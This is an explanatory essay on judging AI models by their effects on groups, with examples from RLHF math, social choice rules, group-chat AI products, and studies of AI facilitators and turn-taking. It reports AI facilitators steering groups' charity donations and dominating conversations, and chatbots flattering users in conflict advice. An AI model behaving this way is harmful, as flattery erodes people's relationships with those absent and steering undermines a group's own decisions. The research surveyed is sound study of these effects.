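# Evaluating AI by its effects on groups as well as by individual ratings

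## What a user's rating records and what it leaves out

Evaluating an AI model by its effects on a group means examining what happens among people who use it together, such as who gets to speak, whether they decide well, and whether they still get along afterwards. AI models are usually evaluated with preference ratings, in which one person scores a model's answer or picks the better of two. Developers use these ratings to compare finished models and to train new ones, and they are sensible to collect for an assistant that one person consults alone. But a model that posts in a work channel or a group chat also changes how the members treat one another, and a member's thumbs-up records only that they thought the answer was good.

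### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An annotator sees a prompt and two candidate answers and says which is better. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that assigns a single number to any answer to any prompt. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

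What ties the numbers to the choices is, in most systems, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

The probability that a person who sees prompt *x* prefers answer *y* to answer *y′* depends only on the gap between the answers' rewards, *r(x,y)* and *r(x,y′)*. Answers with equal rewards have an even chance. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. The developer fits the reward model to recorded choices by adjusting it to make a total penalty as small as possible. Each choice adds a penalty of log(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the winner's reward minus the loser's. The penalty is about 0.13 if the winner leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two.

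In the last step, the language model is trained to increase its reward, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. A setting, β, controls the penalty, and a higher β makes it weaker. At the exact optimum, the model's new probability for an answer is the old one multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and rescaled. With β at 4, an answer that scores half a point more than a rival becomes about seven times more likely, relative to that rival, than it was before this training, so a mild preference among annotators can become a strong tendency in the model.

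Each training example therefore consists of a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer. It doesn't record who judged the answers, and Halpern and colleagues note that the method in effect treats annotators as interchangeable. It also doesn't record anything that happened later. A developer can apply the method to group chats, because the prompt can be a long conversation among several people. But if an answer pleases the person who asked and makes a colleague's earlier suggestion look foolish, the colleague's embarrassment affects the reward only if the judge foresees it and minds. Effects on the relationships between people are even harder to capture. Two members might slowly stop consulting each other, for example, but this won't have happened yet when the judge picks an answer. A developer could ask people to compare a month with one model against a month with another, and the formula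 would still apply, but each person would be reporting only on the part of the group they happened to see.

Critics of RLHF most often complain that raters misjudge answers. Kazeev and Phan (2026), for example, argue in *Position* that in-the-moment feedback favours whatever feels right to a rater given their existing beliefs, which teaches models to flatter. They would rather score a business plan by whether the business survives. Their argument draws on research into flattery by AI models and is mostly about raters who misjudge the quality of an answer. A separate problem is that even a rater who was immune to flattery and right about every fact would have little idea how the AI had affected the other people in the chat.

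### Averaging, voting and measuring

One person's opinion is limited evidence, so it makes sense to collect more. Averaging is the simplest way to combine them, and it reduces the effect of an occasional careless rater. But it also hides disagreement. An answer that half the raters score 5 and half score 1 has the same mean as one that everyone scores 3.

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision, offers more careful methods. In a simple example, a hundred annotators rank three answers. Fifty-one rank them A, B, C, and the other forty-nine rank them B, C, A.

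| Answer | Average share preferring it to a rival | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 2 |
| B | 74.5% | 1 |
| C | 24.5% | 0 |

B comes first in the Borda ranking (middle column), named after an eighteenth-century voting rule, while A comes first in the Copeland ranking (right-hand column). RLHF already involves choosing between these rankings. Halpern and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores, given unlimited comparisons and a reward that can take any value for each answer. Many developers first keep only the majority preference for each pair, which produces the Copeland ranking instead. So no way of pooling ratings is neutral. Borda's rule favours answers that few people object to, and its critics say it rewards blandness.

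Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, want developers to choose openly the rule for combining people's preferences. They estimate each person's preferences separately, define social welfare as a weighted sum of what each person gains from the system's decisions, and show how to add limits, such as on how badly any one person may fare. This is a real advance on anonymous pooling where people want different things. The method accounts for effects on several people, but its evidence about those effects comes from each person's preferences over what the system does.

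Measuring what happened to a group requires different evidence: a record of who answered whom, a survey of the members, or the result of their joint work. No voting rule can recover this evidence from the ballots. This is clearest when the members all agree. Suppose every member of a team prefers an answer that settles the question immediately to one that adds "Marek worked on this last year, ask him". Averaging, Borda and Copeland all select the first answer. Given the ballots, that is the right choice, and Wojtowicz and colleagues formally require a mechanism to deliver what everybody wants when everybody agrees. But if the team then stops asking Marek things and no longer learns what he knows, the ballots don't record that change.

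Writers on alignment mostly use "group" for a category of people, such as a minority whose preferences are outweighed in a pooled reward model. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on socially desirable AI behaviour and found 75 that treated alignment as a matter of aggregating preferences and optimizing for them. These 75 typically take preferences to vary between populations, and the reviewed literature as a whole often leaves the population vague. For measuring group outcomes, though, a group is a set of people who interact with one another, such as four colleagues in a thread. Left-handed people are a category, and a model could satisfy all of them without affecting any conversation between them.

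Großmann (2026) argues more broadly, in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, that good behaviour toward individuals does not guarantee good outcomes for groups. He holds that alignment "does not generally compose": systems that each meet their specification can still form a harmful collective, and a well-behaved collective can still harm the society around it. The studies he cites for the first claim mostly examine AI agents interacting with each other, and he grants that none of them established that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. They are a reason to study human groups, where at least one experiment has found ratings and group outcomes diverging, but they cannot replace such studies.

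### Where an AI sits in a group

An AI can have different roles in a group, and its role determines who sees its output and therefore who can rate it.

The most visible role is that of a teammate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a single Claude, launched in beta in June 2026, that everyone in a channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service, shares. Anyone can give it a task and see what it is doing. If a setting is switched on, it also posts unprompted, for instance to revive a thread that has gone quiet. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presents agents that a team builds once and then uses together in ChatGPT or Slack. These are now generally available to organisations. In Microsoft Teams, people can add Copilot to a group chat as a member, though this feature is still in public preview. Microsoft says Copilot's answers draw on the files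 and chats that the person asking can open. When an answer uses a source that some members cannot open, the person who asked sees the answer first and decides whether to show it to the others. Members without a Copilot licence can read the answers but cannot ask questions.

A facilitator guides how a group talks but is not meant to decide for it. According to Microsoft, the Facilitator agent in Teams meetings posts the agenda or, if it finds none, prompts the group to set goals. It also runs a countdown that everyone can see, takes shared notes and tags absent colleagues who are mentioned repeatedly.

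Other placements hide the AI from most of the people it affects. A private assistant can advise one member of a chat while the conversation goes on. In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, Meta promised a WhatsApp feature of this kind called Side Chat, which would draw on what people are saying in any chat to help a user "without disrupting the main conversation". WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a private side chat feature with Meta AI* reported in June 2026 that trials were under way. An AI can also write what members say to each other. WhatsApp's *Get the Tone of Your Message Right with Private Writing Help* offers to rewrite a draft in a funny, professional or supportive style, in both one-to-one and group chats. The sender picks a version and can judge its quality, but the recipients see a message from a friend and have no occasion to rate the AI that helped write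 it.

An AI account in a public community is the furthest from these cases. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* covers a test on Threads, Meta's public posting network, in which users in five countries could call Meta AI into a discussion to add context, much as people on X do with the chatbot Grok. When one person requests a reply, any number of strangers may read it and argue underneath.

Shared chats for friends and families have fared worse than the workplace products. Microsoft's *Human centered AI* (2025) introduced Copilot Groups, in which Copilot could summarize threads and tally votes for up to 32 people. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* now announces the feature's removal. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says that nobody has been able to create or join a group chat since July 9, 2026, though existing chats in most countries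 still accept messages for now. Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) invited people to use Meta AI in their group chats. The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026) reports that some WhatsApp users said in September 2026 that they no longer could, but WhatsApp had not confirmed this when the article appeared.

According to OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT*, the company taught the model in its group chat pilot to follow the flow of a conversation and decide when to respond and when to stay quiet. Staying quiet may well be the most important social skill of an AI in a group, but users can't rate it with a thumbs-up button, because the button is attached to a message. An annotator could in principle compare a reply with silence, but would have to guess what the members would have said to each other if the model had stayed quiet.

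The makers' own evaluations still focus on individual users. Microsoft says it tested Facilitator and Channel Agent, an AI teammate for project channels, on internal data and deliberately offensive chats, and now evaluates them regularly using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI shows the owners of a workspace agent how many runs it has completed and how many people use it. A meeting tool could score well on all of these measures even if the same two people did all the talking.

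### Outcome, process and perception

There are three kinds of measures of what happens to a group, and an invented example shows how they differ. Ines, Marek and Joy run a neighbourhood tool library that opens eight times a month, and they arrange everything in a group chat. In March they write 60 messages, 42 of which are replies to each other. In April they add an AI to the chat. They again write 60 messages, but 51 go to the AI and only 9 are replies to another volunteer. The AI is quick and polite, and at the end of the month they rate it 5, 5 and 4 out of 5.

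An outcome measure tracks what the whole group achieved or became. Here the most obvious one is the number of openings that had a volunteer at the desk, which was eight in March. Suppose it fell to five in April because Marek and Joy had each told the AI which Saturdays they could not do and assumed that the others had read it. A process measure comes from the record of the interaction, such as the share of messages that answer another member, which fell from 70% to 15%. A perception measure is what members report about the interaction. All three might say they felt heard in the chat, since they got an answer every time, but they might be less sure that the other two knew what they thought.

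That last pair of answers also shows how a perception measure differs from a preference rating. People fill in a form for both, but the rating of 4.7 is about the AI, while the survey questions are about the group. A small change in the wording of those questions can affect whether the survey detects the problem.

Process measures are appealing because software can compute them from a log without asking anybody, but the log has to record correctly who spoke. Microsoft warns that when several people join a Teams meeting from one room with voice recognition off, Teams records their contributions under the room's name. A count of turns per member would then treat everyone in the room as one participant. The numbers also mean little without a measure of the outcome. If volunteers had filled all eight April openings, the fall from 70% to 15% might only have shown that the AI had taken over some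 tedious scheduling, which Ines, Marek and Joy may have been glad to give up. We also can't tell from two months of one chat whether the AI caused the missed openings, since April has school holidays, which could explain them instead.

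## A group study in which ratings and outcomes diverged

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 879 people hold live text discussions in groups of three, most of them with an AI facilitator. They measured outcomes, process and perceptions in the same conversations, and also asked participants which kind of conversation they preferred. People preferred having the facilitator, but it did not measurably help them agree or spread the talking more evenly. Groups with a facilitator also gave noticeably less to one of the charities under discussion.

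### The task

The researchers had $7,200 to give away and let the participants decide how to divide it among nine charities. They recruited the participants online in November 2025 and put them in groups of three, whose members knew each other only by animal names such as Bear and Alligator. In each round, the members privately divided a budget, in percentages, among three of the charities, chatted for five minutes, and then privately divided the budget again. Every group completed three rounds, with new charities and a different kind of facilitation each time, in random order.

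Groups that agreed more had more influence over where the money went, and the researchers checked beforehand that participants understood this. The rule makes the choices matter, but it also gives people a reason to agree on almost anything. A member who holds out for a favourite charity reduces the whole group's influence, including their own.

Study 1 (204 people in 68 groups) compared three fast models from 2025 as facilitators: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Each got the same short instruction to help the group explore its options and reach an exact split. Study 2 (675 people in 225 groups) used only Gemini and compared two styles of facilitation with a condition that had no facilitator. The Summarization facilitator recapped people's views and pointed out common ground, and was told not to suggest any figures. The Principles facilitator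 watched for six listed problems, such as one member staying quiet or a quick agreement that nobody had justified, and was supposed to speak only when it saw one.

### Scoring agreement

The main outcome was consensus, which the researchers measured with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. It comes from research in which several people, known as coders, assign values to the same items. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, presents it as a way to judge how far to trust the resulting data:

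$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D_o* is the disagreement among the coders, and *D_e* is the disagreement expected if their values were unrelated to the items. Alpha is 1 if the coders agree perfectly and 0 if they agree only as much as they would by chance. Parisi and colleagues treat the three members as coders and the three charities as items. Hughes (2021) explains in *krippendorffsalpha* that, for numerical data like these, both kinds of disagreement are averages of squared differences.

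One group in Study 2 opened its chat by announcing these splits:

| | Women's fund | Ocean | Rainforest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Bear | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Pig | 40 | 30 | 30 |

For the women's fund, the members' figures differ by 15, 20 and 5 points, which square to 225, 400 and 25. Doing the same for the other two charities and averaging all nine squares gives *D_o* = 111. Averaging the squared differences between all 36 pairs of figures in the table, regardless of charity, gives *D_e* = 337.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 111/337.5, or 0.67.

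The researchers then convert alpha to a scale from 0 to 100 using the formula (300α + 100)/4, which makes this group's score 75. With three people and three charities, alpha can't fall below −1/3, which converts to 0. Chance-level agreement, where alpha is 0, scores 25. The outcome for each round is the score after the discussion minus the score before it.

Members of a second group announced splits of 50/25/25, 30/30/40 and 25/45/30 between the ocean charity, an orphans' charity and the rainforest charity, in that order. The widest gap between any two members on one charity is 25 points, against 20 in the first group, yet this group scores only 2. The first group scored higher because its members all had the same favourite, while each member of the second had a different one. Three people who each give 40% to a different charity and 30% to each of the others score 0, the same as three people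 who each want to give everything to a different charity. The score is therefore a poor guide to how much money the members disagree about. The team also calculated simpler measures, such as how far the members' splits moved towards each other, and the differences between having a facilitator and not having one were small there too.

### Preference without a measurable gain

| Condition | Rise in consensus score | Turns by members | Variance of members' turns | Words by the AI | "Felt heard" (1–5) |
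|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: no facilitator | 28.9 | 15.0 | 2.22 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Study 2: Summarization | 31.8 | 14.0 | 2.39 | 186 | 4.4 |
| Study 2: Principles | 26.4 | 14.0 | 2.14 | 120 | 4.4 |
| Study 1: Claude 4.5 Haiku | 27.9 | 12.4 | 2.51 | 226 | 4.3 |
| Study 1: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.2 | 10.3 | 1.75 | 539 | 4.1 |
| Study 1: GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 10.9 | 2.07 | 579 | 4.1 |

In Study 2 the average consensus score rose from about 51 before the discussion to around 80 after it, with or without a facilitator. None of the differences between conditions was statistically significant, although the study was large enough to detect fairly small ones. Parisi and colleagues describe the effects of facilitation as consistently positive, but on average consensus rose slightly less with the Principles facilitator than with no facilitator.

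Participants nevertheless favoured the AI when they compared the three rounds at the end, and the preference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). People who said they cared how the money was allocated were especially unlikely to prefer having no AI. Most of those who did prefer having no AI said their group already agreed, and some found the AI disruptive.

The scores people gave straight after each round barely differed between conditions. Average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions of Study 2, and members rated how effectively the group worked together at 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. So the divergence is between the outcome and people's *choice* of facilitator. A company would have seen no difference between the conditions if it only collected satisfaction scores after each conversation, but would have shipped the facilitator if it asked users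 to compare them.

In Study 1, members liked Claude 4.5 Haiku least as a facilitator, yet its groups had the highest average consensus after discussion and their members felt slightly more heard. Haiku spoke about twice per discussion, while the other two models spoke five or six times and wrote more than 80% of all the words in the chat. Members took the most turns in Haiku's groups, but they rated it 3.1 out of 5 for making the discussion more productive, compared with 4.1 for Gemini and 4.2 for GPT-5 mini. Haiku's leads in consensus and feeling heard are small and could well be noise, and it's reasonable to give a facilitator a low mark for productivity if it hardly did anything. Still, a developer who chose among these models by preference would have dropped the one that left people the most room to talk, without evidence that the preferred models did the groups more good.

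Haiku's groups talked more, but they also had the highest variance of turns, a simple measure of how unequally members spoke. Part of that may be arithmetic, since members' turn counts have less room to differ when everyone says less.

### The "illusion of inclusion"

In Study 2 the researchers asked people to explain their preferences in their own words. Among those who chose the Summarization facilitator, 90 comments praised how it included people, for instance by making sure everyone was heard. The same theme came up 106 times among those who chose the Principles facilitator. But the variance of turns hardly changed, and members took about one turn fewer per discussion when an AI was present. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", in which the conversation feels more inclusive although the same people do the talking.

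The Principles facilitator was supposed to address uneven participation. It flagged the problem 277 times, and in 251 of those cases it chose to invite quieter members to speak. It probably sent fewer invitations than that, because it did not post a message after every diagnosis, and the invitations made no clear difference to the balance of turns.

The study's abstract overstates the evidence about how participants felt, though. It gives inclusivity as the primary reason for preferring AI facilitators, which is true only when comments about the two facilitators are combined. People who chose Summarization most often mentioned its recaps (141 comments), and people who chose Principles most often mentioned its questions (134). The abstract also reports greater trust in the process, but none of the survey questions asked about trust. After each round, participants rated whether they had felt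 heard and understood, and the average was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with one. The praise came from people explaining why they liked an AI they had already chosen, and there's no sign that participants as a whole felt more included.

The word "illusion" is also a problem, because a person can be included without speaking more often. Suppose a quiet member makes one good point, the facilitator repeats it, and the other two change their minds. That member has influenced the result and is right to feel heard, even though the number of turns stays the same. Parisi and colleagues recognize that people care about being acknowledged and treated with respect, and they recommend that future studies measure influence and uptake as well as turns. Without those measures, the study shows that facilitation did not equalize speaking, which is a narrower finding than "illusion" suggests.

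### How a summary might steer a group

A consensus score can't detect a change in what people agree on. If all three members give a charity 40%, they score the same as if they had all given it 30% and moved the other 10 points elsewhere in the same way. So the researchers also compared the average share each charity received, and found what they call algorithmic steering. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less in groups with the Principles facilitator than in groups without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with Summarization. The larger shift is about a sixth of the 33% each charity would receive in an even three-way split, and it affected real donations.

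The proposed explanation is that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more official by repeating them in summaries. The repeated figure could then become an anchor, a number that people adjust from when they choose their own. A published conversation from Study 1 shows how this could work. Bear had given two animal charities 40% each and an orphans' charity 20%. Alligator had split everything between the animal charities, but added "I can definitely change". The Gemini facilitator restated both splits and noted that Alligator's would leave the orphans with 0%. Nine seconds later Bear offered to go up to 50% for each animal charity. The facilitator then proposed 50/50/0 to the group and kept asking for agreement until everyone had agreed.

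The group in that conversation might have reached 50/50/0 by itself. All three members had said they preferred the animal charities, and the facilitator twice asked whether anyone wanted to keep something for the orphans. GPT-5 mini intervened more directly in another group. It offered three splits before anyone had proposed one, and a member picked "option b".

Two experiments on individual readers make it plausible that AI summaries can shift opinions. Spiro (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated issues. When the results included an AI summary, people's attitudes moved towards its position. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people judge four products from AI summaries and customer reviews. Whichever source people saw first anchored their judgment, and they often underestimated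 how much the AI summaries had influenced them. But the summaries in both experiments took a side, while the facilitators in Study 2 had instructions to be neutral. Wang and colleagues also found that an AI summary had less influence on people who had already read the reviews. Members of a group chat usually hear from each other before the facilitator sums up, so the anchoring should be weaker there.

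The pattern across the two styles doesn't fit the explanation very well either. If repeating people's figures were the main cause, the Summarization facilitator should have produced the larger shift, but the Principles facilitator did. The explanation also doesn't account for the direction of the shift, since an unusual proposal can be unusually generous as well as unusually mean. The shifts were larger for charities on which unfacilitated participants varied more, and Parisi and colleagues take this as a sign that there were more outlying proposals to amplify. That could be right, but averages also differ more by chance when the underlying figures vary more.

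The shift seems better supported than the explanation for it. The researchers say that these analyses were exploratory and that they had not planned the sample size around them. Comparing nine charities under two facilitators takes 18 tests, and we would expect about one to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The result for the Global Fund for Women has a p-value below 0.001, which remains significant after a strict correction for 18 tests. But the test assumes that the observations are independent, and the answers of three people who have just agreed on a split are not. If the researchers counted members separately instead of by group, the real p-value is higher. The experiment would be worth repeating with this charity named in advance as the one to test.

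### How far the findings reach

The lack of a gain in consensus may have more to do with the task than with the AI. Half of the unfacilitated discussions in Study 2 ended with a score of 100, which a facilitator could not have improved. A quarter ended below about 72, so there was some room for improvement, but not much. Parisi and colleagues raise this point and suggest that facilitation might help more when members have different information or a genuine conflict of interest.

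Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested a case of the first kind. They had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates in a hidden-profile task, in which members could identify the best candidate only by pooling facts that each held alone. Of the 46 groups without facilitation, 15 unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of the 46 groups with an AI facilitator that did not know the answer. Facilitated groups were also much more likely to vote unanimously, so AI facilitation can raise agreement when groups would not otherwise be unanimous.

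Two of their other results are closer to those of the charity study. The inequality in how many words members wrote was similar with and without the AI. Groups that shared one facilitator also rated it more favourably than groups in which each member had a private one, although 26 of 46 groups got the right answer in each case. The higher ratings reflected something real about the experience, but they didn't correspond to better decisions.

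Parisi and colleagues didn't include a human facilitator. They argue that hardly anyone hires a professional for a five-minute meeting, so having no facilitator is the realistic alternative, and that differences among human facilitators would have made the comparison harder to interpret. This is a good answer for someone deciding whether to turn on such a feature, but it leaves open whether the steering has much to do with AI. A human chair who repeats the last number somebody mentioned might steer a group just as much.

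The preference may not last. Few people had an AI facilitator in their chats in 2025, and an hour with strangers is enough time to be impressed by one but perhaps not to get tired of it. The researchers accept that novelty may explain part of the preference and call for longer studies. Those studies would need to follow people who keep working together, because participants who never meet again have little reason to care if the AI talks over them.

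### Flattering advice and the person who isn't there

Ratings can also miss effects on other people when someone consults an AI alone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people on advice about personal conflicts. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the other two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from a Reddit post and read a single reply of either kind. Reddit users had judged the person in that position to be in the wrong, but the participants did not know this.

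Across the experiments, people rated the affirming advice 9–15% higher in quality. They also became more convinced that they were right and 10–28% less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing. When participants wrote to the other person, who did not rate the advice, 50% of those who had received affirming advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

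The design leaves some doubt about how much of the gap comes from flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral answers as approval. The disapproving chatbot could therefore have caused some of the gap by making people more apologetic.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral AI for comparison. When 500 people tried unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. In a separate three-week experiment, people assigned to a flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people assigned to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent about as much time with others. A single conversation with the flattering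 AI did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This counts against one explanation Cheng and colleagues offer for their results, that flattery narrows people's attention to their own side. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether flattery makes people less willing to apologize.

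## Who speaks and who is listened to

Conversational equity is how evenly the human members of a group share the talking and each other's attention. The turn counts in the charity experiment measured only the talking. Uptake, the degree to which others build on what a member said, reflects attention. It is closer than turn counts to what people care about in a conversation, but it is harder to measure, and the software that measures it still makes some basic mistakes.

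### Counting turns

Suppose Ines, Marek and Joy from the tool library discuss late fees, and Ines takes 10 turns, Marek 4 and Joy 1. One measure of the imbalance is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The mean is 5 turns, so the variance is (25 + 1 + 16)/3 = 14. But variance also depends on how much people talk in total. If all three took twice as many turns, it would rise to 56, although each person's share of the conversation would be the same. This makes variance a poor way to compare chats of different lengths.

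The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, avoids the problem:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|}{n \sum_i x_i}$$

*x_i* is the number of turns that member *i* takes, and *n* is the number of members. The numerator is the sum of the gaps between each pair of members, which is 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 turns. The denominator is 3 members times 15 turns in total, or 45. The Gini is therefore 18/45, or 0.40. It would be 0 if everyone spoke equally often.

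Now suppose an AI joins and takes 15 turns, while Ines takes 7, Marek 5 and Joy 3.

| | Before the AI | With the AI, humans only | With the AI counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 10, 4, 1 | 7, 5, 3 | 15, 7, 5, 3 |
| Variance | 14 | 2.7 | 20.8 |
| Gini | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Gini as a share of its maximum | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Smallest member's share | 7% | 20% | 10% |

The humans now speak in more equal amounts, but the AI does half the talking. Conversational equity concerns people, so the Gini coefficient to report is the one for humans only, which is 0.18. On its own, that figure would make the AI look like a good influence, when Ines may just have got tired of competing with it. Anyone who reports the human figure should also give the AI's share of the conversation.

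In a group of three, the Gini is 0.67 if one person does all the talking, and in a group of four it is 0.75. Choi and Nixon (2026), in *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction*, use a version that divides by this maximum, so that groups of different sizes are easier to compare. (The formula they print can't exceed 0.5, though some of their scores do, so it probably lacks a factor of 2.)

The least talkative member's share of turns is a cruder measure, but it can show differences that the Gini does not. With three people, the Gini depends only on the total number of turns and the gap between the most and least talkative members. Turns of 9, 6 and 0 therefore also give 0.40, even though Joy now says nothing.

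Whether we count turns or words can matter more than which formula we use. Choi and Nixon compared 37 teams of three students with 37 teams of two students and an AI. Counted by turns, the AI teams looked slightly more equal (0.20 against 0.28 on the corrected scale, p = 0.06). Counted by words, they were far less equal (0.64 against 0.39), because the AI wrote such long messages. Both scores include the AI as a member, so they don't measure how evenly the two students shared the rest of the conversation.

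### Equal turns and collective intelligence

Much of the interest in equal turn-taking goes back to Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. They gave 192 groups of two to five people a range of tasks, such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation, and found that groups that did well on one tended to do well on others. A single statistical factor, which they called collective intelligence, accounted for over 40% of the variation in scores. Some of the groups wore badges that recorded who was speaking, and those that shared speaking turns less evenly tended to have lower collective intelligence (r = −0.41).

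That is a fairly strong correlation, but the p-value of 0.01 implies it comes from only about 40 groups. Woolley and colleagues also ran a regression with three predictors: turn variance, the proportion of women, and the members' social sensitivity, which they measured by asking people to read emotions from photographs of eyes. All three had similar predictive power, but only social sensitivity was statistically significant.

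Later researchers dispute whether the factor exists. *g versus c* reports two meta-analyses covering 19 samples and 1,359 groups in total. Woolley and her co-authors reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every attempt by independent researchers failed partly or completely. *High-performing teams* examined turn-taking directly and found no significant relationship between it and any of three collective intelligence scores. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* lists several successful replications, but these also come from Woolley and colleagues. It is concerning that results depend so much on who ran the study, though differences in tasks or settings might explain this.

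Even the original finding is a correlation, since nobody tested whether making the groups speak more equally raised their scores. Turns can be uneven because one member is a bully, or because two members are bored and would have done badly however the turns were shared. A lower Gini coefficient is therefore weak evidence that an AI has improved a group's decisions. Equal speaking may still be valuable in itself, because people generally want a say in what affects them.

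### Measuring uptake

Choi and Nixon calculate uptake in two ways. In the first, software converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that messages on similar subjects get similar lists. It then takes the next four messages, keeps those written by other people, and averages their similarity to the original message. Some similarity is inevitable because everybody is discussing the same task, so the software subtracts the message's average similarity to other people's messages from elsewhere in the conversation.

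The second method looks for phrases such as "good point" in the next three messages. A phrase in the first message counts as 1, in the second as 0.7 and in the third as 0.49. If Marek suggests a cap on fees, Ines replies "good idea" in the first message after his and Joy writes "agree" in the third, his suggestion scores 1.49.

To test these methods, Choi and Nixon had a language model write chats among three students, two of whom were supposed to ignore the third's ideas. Neither score clearly identified the ignored student. The other two often repeated an idea to dismiss it, which made their replies similar to it, and they wrote "yeah" so often that everyone seemed to be endorsed. The published list of phrases also includes the bare word "agree", so "I don't agree" would count in favour of an idea. Inequality of turns was much easier to detect. The corrected Gini averaged 0.45 in chats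 where the third student was supposed to say little and 0.09 in balanced ones.

An AI in the chat also complicates uptake scores. In the real student teams, people's messages scored 0.84 for endorsement and the AI's scored 0.25. Choi and Nixon explain that the AI often praised the students, who rarely praised it back. A chatbot that answers everything with "Great point!" could therefore raise every member's uptake score even if the members had stopped listening to each other. Leaving out the AI's replies would fix this. It is harder to tell whether the group considered and rejected a suggestion or ignored it. That probably requires a person or a capable language model to read each suggestion and what followed it.

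### What happens between the humans

Group Communication Analysis (GCA) applies the same idea to a whole conversation. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2026) describes its six measures. *Participation* is how much a person contributes. *Responsivity* is how far their messages pick up on what teammates said, and *social impact* is how far teammates' messages pick up on theirs. *Newness* is how much of what they say has not already been said by anyone in the conversation, including themselves. *Internal cohesion* is how closely their messages resemble their own earlier ones, and *communication density* is how concisely they convey information.

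In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, posted in July 2026, Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, used GCA to compare 33 student teams. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), 17 teams had three students and 16 had two students and an AI. The AI ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and played a peer called "Clever Lamarr". Each team spent about 18 minutes in a text chat deciding whether to send rescuers up a mountain for a stranded climber. Midway, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings.

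The AI had the highest participation score in all 16 of its teams, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. Students who worked with it scored about a third lower on responsivity and social impact than students in all-human teams. The researchers interpret this as a loss of communication between the humans. Students in teams with the AI also reported a weaker sense of belonging (4.58, compared with 5.27 in all-human teams) and lower status, meaning they felt voice and influence were less equally shared. The difference in belonging was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests, while the difference in status was clearer. In teams where the AI took up more of the conversation, students felt less valued (r = −0.52), though with only 16 teams the true correlation could be close to zero.

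The obvious weakness is that the AI teams had two humans and the others had three. A student with an AI teammate had only one other person to respond to and only one who could build on what they said, and that alone might lower the scores. The gap was there from the start and the researchers found no sign that it grew, which is compatible with this explanation. The students' lower participation scores are even less informative, because GCA appears to score participation relative to an equal share, so an AI that talks the most automatically lowers the others' scores.

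But the earlier experiment by Choi and colleagues had the same imbalance, and its students showed no such loss. It compared 37 teams of each kind, apparently the same teams that Choi and Nixon analysed. Each team had 20 minutes to rank 15 items by importance for survival on the moon or in a frozen wilderness.

| | Students with an AI | Students in all-human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain rescue: responsivity | 0.065 | 0.098 |
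| Mountain rescue: social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Survival ranking: responsivity | 0.092 | 0.080 |
| Survival ranking: social impact | 0.09 | 0.08 |

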